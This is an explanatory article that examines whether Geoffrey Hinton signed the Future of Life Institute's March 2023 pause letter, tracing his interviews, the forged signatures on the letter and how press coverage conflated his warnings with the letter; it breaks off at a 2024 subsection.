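# Did Geoffrey Hinton sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI?

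## The pause letter of March 2023 and the names on it

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio signed it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote the pause letter and hosted it on its website with a form for adding signatures.

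Hinton and Bengio are computer scientists who helped found deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies systems such as ChatGPT. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and the press often calls the three men the "godfathers of AI". In March 2023 Hinton was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, one of the companies building the kind of system that FLI wanted to halt. Bengio was a professor in Montreal and the scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta. Towards AI's *On the Open Letter to Halt New AI Developments* presented the three laureates as responding to the letter in different ways: Bengio signed it, LeCun publicly rejected it, and Hinton, as The New York Times reported that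 May, had not signed.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", the language model that OpenAI had released earlier in March. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed these protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

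FLI wrote that its request "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Research could continue, and FLI wanted more of it to go into making existing systems accurate, interpretable and robust. A few days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated that FLI was not proposing a ban on research or on products already on the market, and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". The letter also asks policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research, among other measures. FLI conceded that these measures would take longer than six months.

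Some of the letter's terms were vague. In the Fortune report *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) pointed out that FLI had neither defined the "power" of a model nor explained how anyone would verify a halt. FLI partly answered the first point in its FAQ, saying that the amount of computation in a training run is a fair proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. The length of the pause was also open to interpretation. In the LessWrong discussion *FLI open letter*, one commenter argued that people who wanted an indefinite pause could sign in good conscience because the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months.

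The signatories did not all want the same thing, and some did not much want the pause. Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, signed and then tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. FLI wrote in its FAQ that it did not expect signatories to agree with it completely. A signature is therefore a rough guide to a person's views, and a missing signature is even rougher, because the person may have disliked the pause, disliked the wording or had some other reason not to sign.

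### Dates, signatories and counts

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public first saw it almost a week later, after FLI had circulated it under embargo. Vice reported that it was published on Tuesday, 28 March. Perrigo's (2023) *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* appeared on TIME's website at 12:01 a.m. New York time on 29 March, and Kahn's story followed later that morning. Later accounts use both the printed date and the release date. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, for instance, gives the printed date as the day FLI made the letter public.

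Besides Bengio, the early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The physicist John Hopfield, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hinton in 2024, also signed. Perrigo found no OpenAI employees on the list but at least four from Google, three of them at its AI laboratory DeepMind.

The count grew fast and then levelled off. Perrigo gave more than 1,000 names and Kahn more than 1,100. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 by Friday, 31 March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave a figure of 27,565 for 5 May, and its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed more than 30,000 in September. In August 2026 the counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810, with the form still open.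 Nearly nine in ten of those signatures had arrived within six weeks of the letter's release. Vice's figure of more than 30,000 in the first week does not fit this series. It may include signatures that FLI had collected but not yet displayed, or it may be a mistake.

### Why Bengio signed

Before Bengio signed the letter, FLI's staff consulted him, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations on the text. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March, the day he appeared with FLI representatives at an online press conference.

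Bengio explained why he signed in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, posted on his website in April 2023. He wanted to alert the public that AI development was accelerating and outpacing precaution and ethics. He wrote that his opinion had changed recently and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". He argued that ChatGPT had raised the commercial stakes, and that companies might now rush to build giant systems and abandon their decade-long habits of transparency and open science. Less cautious firms had gained an advantage, he wrote, and he suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for regulation that would put all firms on an equal footing.

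He mostly stressed dangers that come from people. Machines that can pass for people in conversation give propagandists a new tool, and ever stronger tools concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He also took longer-term risks seriously, including systems that do harm against their programmers' intentions. But he considered it technically wrong to suggest that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and he distanced himself from much of what "longtermists" (people who give great moral weight to the far future) had written about such risks. He added that signing a letter on one specific subject did not tie him to his fellow signatories' other opinions.

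He also did not expect much from the six months. According to Mila, he cautioned at the press conference that the time would not be enough for society to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere". In his post, he called the hope of slowing the technology giants slim and compared the effort to climate policy, where reducing even part of the damage is worthwhile.

### False names and FLI's checks

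Anyone could type a name into FLI's form, and false names appeared on the list in the first days. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported for the news site Pirate Wires that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates were listed near the top even before the embargo lifted. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the release, Altman's name reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Perrigo also saw Altman's name appear and then disappear, and warned readers that TIME could not confirm every signature. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) later reported that Altman thought the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

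Vice found two more impostors, one posing as the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the other as LeCun. The LeCun entry matters most here because it shows that somebody could list a "godfather of AI" without his consent. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. Commenters on LessWrong noticed both false entries within the first days (Xi's had the word "People's" misspelled) and complained that FLI had published submitted names without holding them first. One commenter, who had helped run an earlier petition, said its organisers read every name before posting it, which slowed the list by an hour or two and kept out many of the fakes.

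FLI responded by pausing the display of new signatures, with a little over 1,100 names showing. It said in a notice that it was still collecting signatures but would not display them until its checks caught up, and that it had directly verified the names near the top. In the FAQ, it blamed the early trouble on people who had shared the embargoed letter on social media, and again vouched for the names at the top. FLI went further when it told Vice that it had verified all signatories through direct communication. That claim is hard to reconcile with the entry for Xi, so the narrower assurance is safer to rely on.

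The Future of Life Institute's website now describes two levels of checking for signatures on its open letters. It marks a signature as verified if its staff have been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration of having signed. Every other published name has passed an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a staff member. The email check shows only that somebody controls an address, and that person could be using someone else's name. The reviewer is more likely to notice a fake signature from Xi Jinping than one from a plausible professor. A name on the list is therefore weak evidence that the person signed, and a screenshot of the list from its first days is weaker still. Gorrell, Vice and Perrigo do not mention Hinton among the false names, so there is no sign that a forged entry started the confusion about him.

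### What the list can prove about Hinton

The errors in those first days all consisted of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listing people who had not signed. The best place to check whether it left out a famous person who had signed is the PDF of the letter that FLI produced on 5 May 2023, which has about 110 names below the text. Bengio is first, Russell second and Hopfield ninth. Hinton is not listed, and the only Geoffrey is Geoffrey Odlum, a retired American diplomat.

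FLI called these names "a sample of the most prominent signatories", and they make up less than half a percent of the 27,565. The PDF therefore doesn't strictly rule out that Hinton was among the rest, but it comes close. The sample includes a children's book author and several assistant professors, so it is very hard to believe that the same editors would have left out a Turing Award winner whose departure from Google had been in the news all week. Working for Google wouldn't explain his absence either, because the sample includes three DeepMind researchers.

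Bengio's case shows that when a scientist this prominent signs, there is public evidence beyond FLI's list. He explained his signature on his website, his institute announced it, and he defended it to reporters and later in a radio interview for WNYC Studios. Hinton made no such declaration, and four days before FLI produced the PDF, the Times reported that he had not signed.

Hinton's name does appear on two older letters connected with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). One is FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The other is a letter on autonomous weapons, which Tegmark (2015), writing as FLI's president, announced in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reprinted that letter with Hinton among the signatories. Neither letter asked laboratories to stop training AI systems.

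## What Hinton did and said in May 2023

### Leaving Google

Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May 2023, when The New York Times published a report by Cade Metz, who had interviewed him at his home in Toronto the week before. Hinton told Metz he had quit so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He had given notice in April and had spoken by phone on 27 April with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

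Metz wrote that Hinton had signed neither of two recent open letters, and that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left Google. The first was the pause letter. The second, published several days later, came from 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society. Offering what they called "a balanced perspective", they praised AI's uses in medicine, weather prediction and materials design, listed worries about errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs, and called for more research and for regulation of applications, but not for a pause. All 19 were past, present or incoming presidents of the society, an office Hinton had never held, so his absence from their letter is not evidence of his opinions.

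Metz mentioned Hinton's job and his not signing the pause letter in the same sentence, but did not write that one caused the other. Hinton thought the report gave a wrong impression of why he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted a tweet from that day in which he denied that he had quit to criticise the company. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had "acted very responsibly". Later that week, he told the American public broadcaster PBS that he could have spoken freely while at Google, but that anyone who works for a company tends to "self-censor".

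That habit may well have discouraged him from signing in March, since FLI was asking Google, among others, to stop training its largest models. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because by the first week of May he was free to sign and FLI's form was still open, yet he spent the month telling interviewers that a pause would not work. When he explained why he had not signed, he cited feasibility and did not mention his employer.

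### His answers about the letter

Metz's report includes no comment from Hinton on the pause letter, but it contains most of the argument he later made against it. Hinton told Metz that the technology giants were locked in a competition that might be impossible to stop, and that it would grow into a global race that only some sort of global regulation could end. He doubted that such regulation was possible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or country is working on AI in secret.

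Hinton applied this to the letter the next day, when Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked him whether the world should "pull the plug" on AI. He replied that he did not think anyone could stop the progress. "I didn't sign the petition," he said, because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", and checking whether people had stopped would be very hard. This is the most direct evidence on the question, since Hinton said it himself on television five weeks after the letter's release. CNN also reported it in a written story by Korn, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. Hinton overstated what the letter asked for. He called it a petition to "stop working on A.I.", but FLI had asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

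On 3 May, Hinton spoke at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he said it might be rational to stop developing AI, but naive to expect anyone to do so. He said that in a capitalist system nobody can stop Google from competing with Microsoft, and that the same holds for the United States and China. He did not think Google had done anything wrong by competing.

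In an interview on Friday, 5 May, Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", a phrase that other outlets picked up. *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than climate change* reports that he shared the signatories' concern that AI might threaten human existence. He thought the danger was so near that "we ought to be working very hard right now" on it, with large sums spent on looking for a remedy.

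Reuters introduced that quotation by writing that Hinton "disagreed with pausing research". That wording is Reuters' own and covers far more than FLI had asked for, although the same story describes the letter correctly a few paragraphs earlier. Reuters did not print the question it asked Hinton, so it is unclear whether he was dismissing six months without larger training runs or a general stop to research. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023), published in Fortune, makes this even less clear by applying the quotation to "a pause in A.I. development". It also changes the day of the remark to Wednesday.

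An interview of 9 May confirms that Hinton did not sign the letter. In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), the interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, described the letter as a request for a six-month pause and asked Hinton why he had not signed. "I thought it was completely unrealistic," Hinton answered. He said AI would be so useful for reading medical scans, designing better solar cells, predicting floods and understanding climate change that people were bound to develop it. The letter was "maybe a sensible way of getting media attention", he said, but a pause was not "a sensible thing to ask for" because it "just wasn't feasible". His rough estimate was that 99 percent of the money was going into developing AI and 1 percent into its dangers, and he wanted the split to be more like 50-50.

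On 28 May, National Public Radio stated Hinton's position a little more strongly than he had. Allyn (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI*, told listeners that Hinton "refused to sign the letter because it didn't make sense to him". In the broadcast, Hinton himself made his usual point that the research "will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". "Refused" suggests that somebody had asked him to sign, but Hinton didn't mention an invitation from FLI in any of these interviews.

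### Undesirable or unachievable

In May 2023 Hinton repeatedly objected to the pause letter because he thought the laboratories would never all keep to a pause, not because he thought a pause would do harm if they did. He did call it undesirable to end AI development altogether.

Hinton's statements about AI's benefits are easy to mistake for objections to the pause. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that he expected AI to do far more good than harm in the near future, and that he therefore did not want people to "stop developing this stuff". On feasibility, he said that if everybody in the United States stopped, China "would just get a big lead". He was more emphatic on PBS on 5 May, in an interview that Bennett and Cuevas published as *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, saying that "it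 will be a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". He gave the example of a computer doctor that has seen hundreds of millions of patients, including many with the same rare disease as yours. He was answering a question about the uses he had once imagined for AI, and nobody had mentioned a six-month pause. In a tweet the same day, which Daniel quoted, he wrote that "we should continue to develop it" and put comparable resources into making it safe.

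FLI could have accepted all of this, since a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4 would have delayed Hinton's computer doctor by at most six months.

Other remarks suggest that he would have liked a pause if he had thought one possible. He told Metz that companies should not "scale this up more until they have understood whether they can control it". That is close to what FLI asked for, but goes further in having no time limit. At EmTech he conceded that stopping might be rational. He never said in these interviews that he would support a pause that everyone observed, so this is an inference, but it fits his words better than the idea that he thought a pause would be harmful. His remarks in May also did not commit him to opposing every kind of halt, and in 2025 he supported a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

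One of Hinton's arguments counts somewhat against a pause. He told Amanpour and Company that people will learn to control a superintelligent system only by running many small experiments on it while they develop it, before it is out of control, and that philosophers speculating in advance would not get far. If he is right, halting development also halts some of the learning about safety. But Hinton did not use this argument against the letter, and researchers could have kept experimenting with GPT-4 during the six months. He came closer to such an objection in early 2024, at a Toronto event that IT World Canada reported in *The world according to Hinton*. Asked whether AI was moving too fast, he said yes, but added "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down", and gave this as the main reason he had not signed. He said that slowing down was not feasible and was "not the main point",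 which was to work out how to make AI systems benevolent.

Hinton's feasibility argument, in its simplest version, was that China would carry on if America stopped. That counts only against America stopping alone, whereas FLI wanted a verified pause that included every key actor. To reject that proposal as infeasible, Hinton also had to claim that nobody could verify a pause. He thought that work could go on in secret, while FLI thought that only a handful of organisations could train such models and that the amount of computation would serve as a measure. Hinton did not discuss FLI's proposal in these interviews.

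He was also more hopeful about China than his remark on the petition suggests. In the same CNN interview, he said the United States and China should be able to agree on preventing an AI takeover, since both would lose, as both would in a nuclear war. This is consistent with his earlier remark if governments share an interest in keeping control of AI but would each give up wealth and power by ceasing to build it. They might then cooperate on safety research and still refuse to pause. That view is reasonable, but it depends on safety research catching up while development continues, and Hinton said repeatedly that month that he did not know whether the problem had a solution.

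### What the signatories expected

Doubting that a pause was realistic was not enough to keep people from signing, since most of the signatories who were asked had that doubt. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They received 37 contributions, interviewing 21 people in person or by call while the others filled in a form. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. One of them, the former technology executive Alessandro Perilli, did not believe that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause".

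Some signatories had more serious objections than Hinton's. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. A large majority of the contributors did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Hinton took such outcomes seriously, so he was closer to FLI on the letter's most dramatic claim than most of these signatories were.

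They had signed for other reasons. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a race that none of them could leave on its own. Alan Winfield, who works on the ethics of robotics, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted the public to pay attention, which was also Bengio's main reason. He too had expected little from the six-month pause itself.

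Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find, then added nearly every early signatory connected with MIT in the hope of more replies. About a quarter of those contacted replied. They also point out that their sample leaves out anyone who shared the letter's caution but rejected its solution, which is a fair description of Hinton. We therefore cannot tell from their figures how common doubt was among all the signatories, or whether doubters were less likely to sign. Their study can still show that a person could think the pause would never happen and sign anyway, since a few clear cases are enough for that.

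Hinton's doubts about feasibility do not by themselves explain why he did not sign the letter when Bengio did. Most likely, the two men saw the purpose of signing differently. Bengio and many of those interviewed treated the letter as a warning, and whether laboratories would obey it mattered little to them. Hinton also saw its value as a warning, as his remark about media attention shows, but he judged it by what it asked for. His job at Google probably added to his reluctance in March, though only Hinton can say how much.

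### The extinction statement

On 30 May Hinton signed a different text, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause or any other specific measure. Hinton's name is first on the list of signatories, and Bengio's is second.

The evidence for this signature is much better than a name on a web form. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, showed the statement to Hinton and a few other prominent experts before it went to the laboratories. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton first among the signatories and explains that CAIS verified signatures by email confirmation or personal contact.

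CAIS left out policy on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that the sentence was meant to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. They included several company leaders whom Fortune listed as having sat out the March letter:

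- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, whose name had appeared on the pause letter only as a forgery;
- Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind;
- Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic;
- Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed the statement. Stuart Russell, Emad Mostaque and Bengio signed both the March letter and the May statement. Musk and Wozniak had signed in March but did not sign in May. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed the statement, and LeCun had not signed by the day of its release.

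Fortune's David Meyer suspected that the lack of detail drew in the executives, who could stress the power of their technology without accepting any limit on it. That may be true of people running AI companies, but it does not fit Hinton, who had just left one and had spent the month asking for about half of the money in AI to go toward keeping it under control.

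## How reports joined Hinton's warnings to the letter

Searches found only one page stating outright that Hinton signed the pause letter, a short summary on a site that republishes technology articles. Far more reports mention his warnings alongside the letter without saying whether he signed it, which could easily lead readers to think he did. Journalists began doing this in March 2023, a month before he left Google, using a television interview he had recorded before FLI published the letter.

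### The CBS interview

Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed Hinton at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to a video description that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. That was about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 and three weeks before the date printed on the letter. CBS (2023) gives the air date as 25 March, a few days before the letter became public.

In the written version, CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (2023), Hinton said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less. He said only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He thought it "very reasonable for people to be worrying about these issues now" and was concerned that AI could give a handful of companies or governments enormous power. Neither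 he nor CBS News mentioned a pause.

CBS News also cut short his answer about extinction. In the full interview, he added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it did not wipe us out, and that he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". That sounds like an early form of the objection he made in May to the pause.

When FLI released the letter, journalists could quote a recent CBS interview with Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in the field. The Week's *Do we need to pause the 'out-of-control' AI arms race*, published within days of the letter, correctly named seven signatories, including Bengio but not Hinton. It then began its summary of commentators' views with Hinton's answers to CBS, without telling readers that he had given them four weeks before the letter came out. In an article about whether to pause AI, his remark that worry was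 "very reasonable" looks like a favorable comment on the letter.

The Week next quoted Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Marcus remarked that he, Hinton and Musk were rarely "even in partial agreement". The Week listed both Musk and Marcus as signatories, so a reader could reasonably suppose that Hinton had signed too.

The remark was not about the letter. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a post in his online newsletter, Marcus was discussing Hinton's CBS interview and a thought experiment about AI risk that Marcus had put on Twitter in response. Musk had joined the discussion of the thought experiment. The three men partly agreed that AI was worth worrying about. Marcus mentioned the letter in his next sentence, which The Week did not quote: "Musk and I also both signed a letter of concern" from FLI. He did not include Hinton.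 He added that the letter was under embargo until the following day, which dates the post to 28 March. Marcus had opened with Hinton's concerns and was defending his decision to publicise them, so he had good reason to mention a signature if he knew of one.

The Week was unclear about Hinton's relation to the letter, but it did report that Hinton, Musk and Marcus had different fears. Marcus understood Hinton and Musk to be worried about machines that rapidly improve themselves. In the near term, he was more worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable, widely used systems with access to other software.

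### Reports of 29 March

Some reporters did check where Hinton stood on the day most people first heard of the letter. *千人联名叫停 AI 研究* ("A thousand people jointly call for a halt to AI research", 2023), by the Chinese technology publication Founder Park, went through the list of signatories as of 4 p.m. Beijing time, when it had 1,125 names. It noted that Bengio was at the top and asked about the other two of deep learning's "big three", Hinton and LeCun. It reported that Hinton had not yet taken a public position, though he had always praised OpenAI's results, and that LeCun had denied signing after somebody on Twitter claimed that both he and Bengio had.

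Founder Park also watched for false names. Its reporters tested FLI's form with an invented name, looked for the Altman entry shown in a circulating screenshot without finding it, and saw the total fall by two before they published. They would probably have reported a forged entry for Hinton if they had seen one. The Chinese portal Sina reposted the article in September 2026 under the new date. The original date appears near the top, but anyone who misses it will take the article to mean that Hinton had still not commented publicly on the letter as of September 2026.

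BigDATAwire's *Open Letter Urges Pause on AI Research* (2023), also from 29 March, reported that top researchers were split, with Bengio for the pause and LeCun against it. It mentioned Hinton only as the third winner of their Turing Award, which is accurate but doesn't show which side he was on.

The one outright error concerns the same day, though the page doesn't show when it was made. BestHub, a site for software developers, carries 21CTO's *Why Top AI Leaders Are Calling for a 6‑Month Pause* under a one-sentence summary. According to the summary, "Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Geoffrey Hinton and over a thousand AI experts signed" the letter. The article itself does not list Hinton as a signatory. It opens with "Elon Musk and a group of AI experts and industry executives", names Musk, Wozniak and Mostaque among more than a thousand signatories, and ends with a list of eight that starts with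 Bengio and does not include Hinton.

Hinton's name appears once in the 21CTO article, in a sentence about prominent figures who "have recently voiced concerns that AI could become a threat to humanity". The other two people named in that sentence are Marcus, who signed the letter, and Altman, who did not. All three had voiced concern, so the grouping is accurate, but readers can't tell from the sentence who signed.

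The summary seems to have combined several passages from the article. Musk and the date are in the article's opening, and Wozniak and the thousand signatories are two paragraphs further down. If Hinton's name came from the article at all, it came from the sentence about concern. The summary uses one verb, "signed", for everyone it names, so it lists Hinton, who had voiced concern, as a signatory. Naming Altman instead would have produced the same error.

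BestHub says it "distilled and summarized" the material before republishing it, but not whether a person or a program did this. The article also gets the letter's title wrong, calling it "Pause Large‑Scale AI Research", so the text may already have been translated or condensed before BestHub summarized it. The writer of the summary may also have already believed that Hinton had signed, and not taken his name from the article.

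The searches that found this page covered the English-language web, some Chinese-language pages and research papers. They did not cover news archives, books or official records, which may contain other cases. They found no published correction by BestHub or anyone else. This evidence does not show that the error was widespread in print, and a summary on a little-known site is unlikely to have misled many people. More plausibly, readers of mostly accurate journalism could have put the two facts together themselves.

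### The resignation stories

When Hinton left Google, reporters needed to explain why his warning mattered, and the letter was the obvious background. DW reported his resignation, then mentioned the "growing fears in the field" and the technology leaders who had signed a letter in March. The connection is fair, because Hinton shared much of the signatories' alarm. But a reader who remembers only that a famous scientist and an open letter both warned about AI that spring could easily assume he signed it.

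Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, published the week Hinton resigned, quoted his "not inconceivable" from the CBS interview and said that about 1,400 technology leaders had signed the letter "around that time". It then wrongly stated that LeCun, who had won the Turing Award with Hinton, "also signed the letter". LeCun had publicly denied this five weeks earlier. A reader who stopped there might have concluded from the word "also" that both men had signed, but the article reported further down that Hinton had told CNN he had not.

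The magazine did not name Bengio in the article or explain where it got the claim. It may have known that one of Hinton's fellow laureates had signed and picked the wrong one, or it may have relied on the false LeCun entry from the letter's first days. Either way, a professional publication attributed one Turing Award winner's signature to another, so readers could plausibly have done the same with Hinton.

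Smithsonian Magazine also changed his reason for not signing. He had told CNN that people in China would not stop. The magazine turned that prediction into advice to the United States, writing that he did not believe it "should stop its progress" while countries such as China carried on.

The nickname in the magazine's headline probably added to the confusion. CBS News had called Hinton the "godfather of artificial intelligence" in March, but he shares the title with Bengio and LeCun. Many readers will therefore take "A godfather of AI signed the pause letter", which is true of Bengio, to be about Hinton. Fortune (2023) came close to inviting this mistake on 19 July, when it wrote that "two of the three" godfathers saw AI as a potential source of humanity's downfall and moved straight on to the people who had signed the letter in March. The two were presumably Hinton and Bengio, and only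 Bengio had signed. No source documents a reader making this mistake, so the nickname's role is an inference.

Other reports from May make it much harder to think that Hinton signed. On 8 May Daniel described the letter under the subheading "But no A.I. pause?", named Musk and Wozniak as signatories, and began the next sentence, "But Hinton told Reuters". He did not write that Hinton had declined to sign, but no attentive reader would have counted Hinton among the signatories. HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity* repeated Reuters' overbroad phrase that Hinton disagreed with "pausing research" and compared his view with Bill Gates's doubts about asking one group to pause, but it correctly presented him as not supporting the pause.

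### A letter he had signed

Hinton did sign an open letter about the dangers of AI in the spring of 2023, the extinction statement published on 30 May. Someone who remembered his signature but not the text could easily attribute it to the more famous pause letter, which had come out two months earlier and which many of the same people had signed.

Some coverage discussed the statement and the March letter together and did little to distinguish them. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day the statement was released, called it "yet another warning" and named Hinton, Altman and Hassabis among those who had signed. She then immediately discussed the March letter and its more than 1,000 signatories. None of the three had signed the letter. Every sentence was correct, but "yet another" made the statement sound like a continuation of the same campaign.

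On the same day, Fortune avoided the confusion in a few words by listing Hinton among the "leading players who sat out the previous open letter". It added that he had refrained from criticising any company while he worked for Google. Readers may take this as his reason for not signing, but he gave a different one in interviews. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* likewise clearly identified Bengio as a signatory of the earlier letter.

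CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported on 5 June that Marcus had signed the March letter but not the extinction statement. Hinton did the opposite, so anyone who assumes that the same worried people signed both texts will be wrong about both men.

### Later accounts

Research papers that mention the letter tend to name only a few of its signatories, and they name them correctly. *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models*, a medical paper from 2023, names Musk and Wozniak. *We're only human after all* (2024), a critique of human-centred AI, adds the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp and Bengio. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper about the duty of states to regulate AI, mentions Hinton only in a long list of prominent people who have expressed worry about existential risk. The list mixes signatories of the pause letter,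 such as Bengio, Musk and Wozniak, with people who did not sign it, such as Hinton and Altman. It is accurate, but a similar list in 21CTO's article became inaccurate when somebody condensed the article.

Neuron Makers' *The Warning*, a chapter of an anonymous web book, never says that Hinton signed the pause letter, but it could leave readers with that impression. The chapter is mainly about his departure from Google. It credits the letter with bringing together "a Turing Award winner and the co-inventor of the personal computer", without naming either. They are Bengio and Wozniak, but Hinton is the only Turing Award winner the chapter has been following for several pages. The chapter also miscounts the laureates. It says that Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, that "the third of the three so-called godfathers" did too, and that LeCun, "the fourth name" associated with the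 trio, did not. There are only three, and LeCun is the third.

A newer source of confusion is FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, which Hinton did sign. The Decoder reported it under the headline *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, which refers to FLI by its 2023 letter, and named Hinton and Bengio among the new signatories. Hinton has therefore signed a letter from the "AI Pause group", but it was the 2025 statement, not the 2023 letter.

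## Letters Hinton signed later, and his view of slowing AI from 2024 to 2026

### The 2024 Nobel Prize

In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on artificial neural networks in the 1980s. Unlike Hinton, Hopfield had signed the pause letter. Hopfield had built a network that stored patterns and could find the closest match to a new one. Hinton extended the idea to networks that learn to recognise similar patterns in new data.

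FLI itself distinguished between them. Aguirre (2024), in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*, praised both laureates for sounding the alarm about AI. "In March 2023, Hopfield signed our Open Letter," he wrote, and in the next sentence he turned to Hinton, who had left Google "two months later" to speak freely about the dangers. (It was closer to five weeks after the letter's release.)

Aguirre's statement is strong evidence that Hinton didn't sign, though he doesn't say so outright. FLI holds the full list of signatures, and Aguirre, its executive director, had dealt with the forged entries in March 2023. He was writing to connect both laureates with FLI's cause, and a second Nobel laureate's signature would have been the best link he could mention, but for Hinton he cited a resignation instead. His statement almost removes the slight doubt left by FLI's PDF of May 2023, which listed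 only a sample of the names.

Gizmodo's *Nobel Prize Goes to ‘Godfathers of AI’* also got the facts right, describing Hopfield as one of the letter's most notable signatories and Hinton only as someone who had been talking about his concerns. But its headline gives both men the nickname, and its opening paragraphs attribute to both the view that progress "needs to be constrained", so a hurried reader could think both signed. Hinton shared each of his two best-known prizes with a signatory, the Turing Award with Bengio and the Nobel with Hopfield, so a statement that a Turing Award winner or a Nobel laureate signed the pause letter can be true without referring to him. Searches found no report that mistakenly lists Hinton as a signatory because of the Nobel Prize.

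### Letters of 2024

At the Toronto event on 9 February 2024, eight months before the prize, Hinton was still firmly against slowing AI. The Logic (2024), which also covered the event, reported that FLI's list included Bengio but not Hinton.

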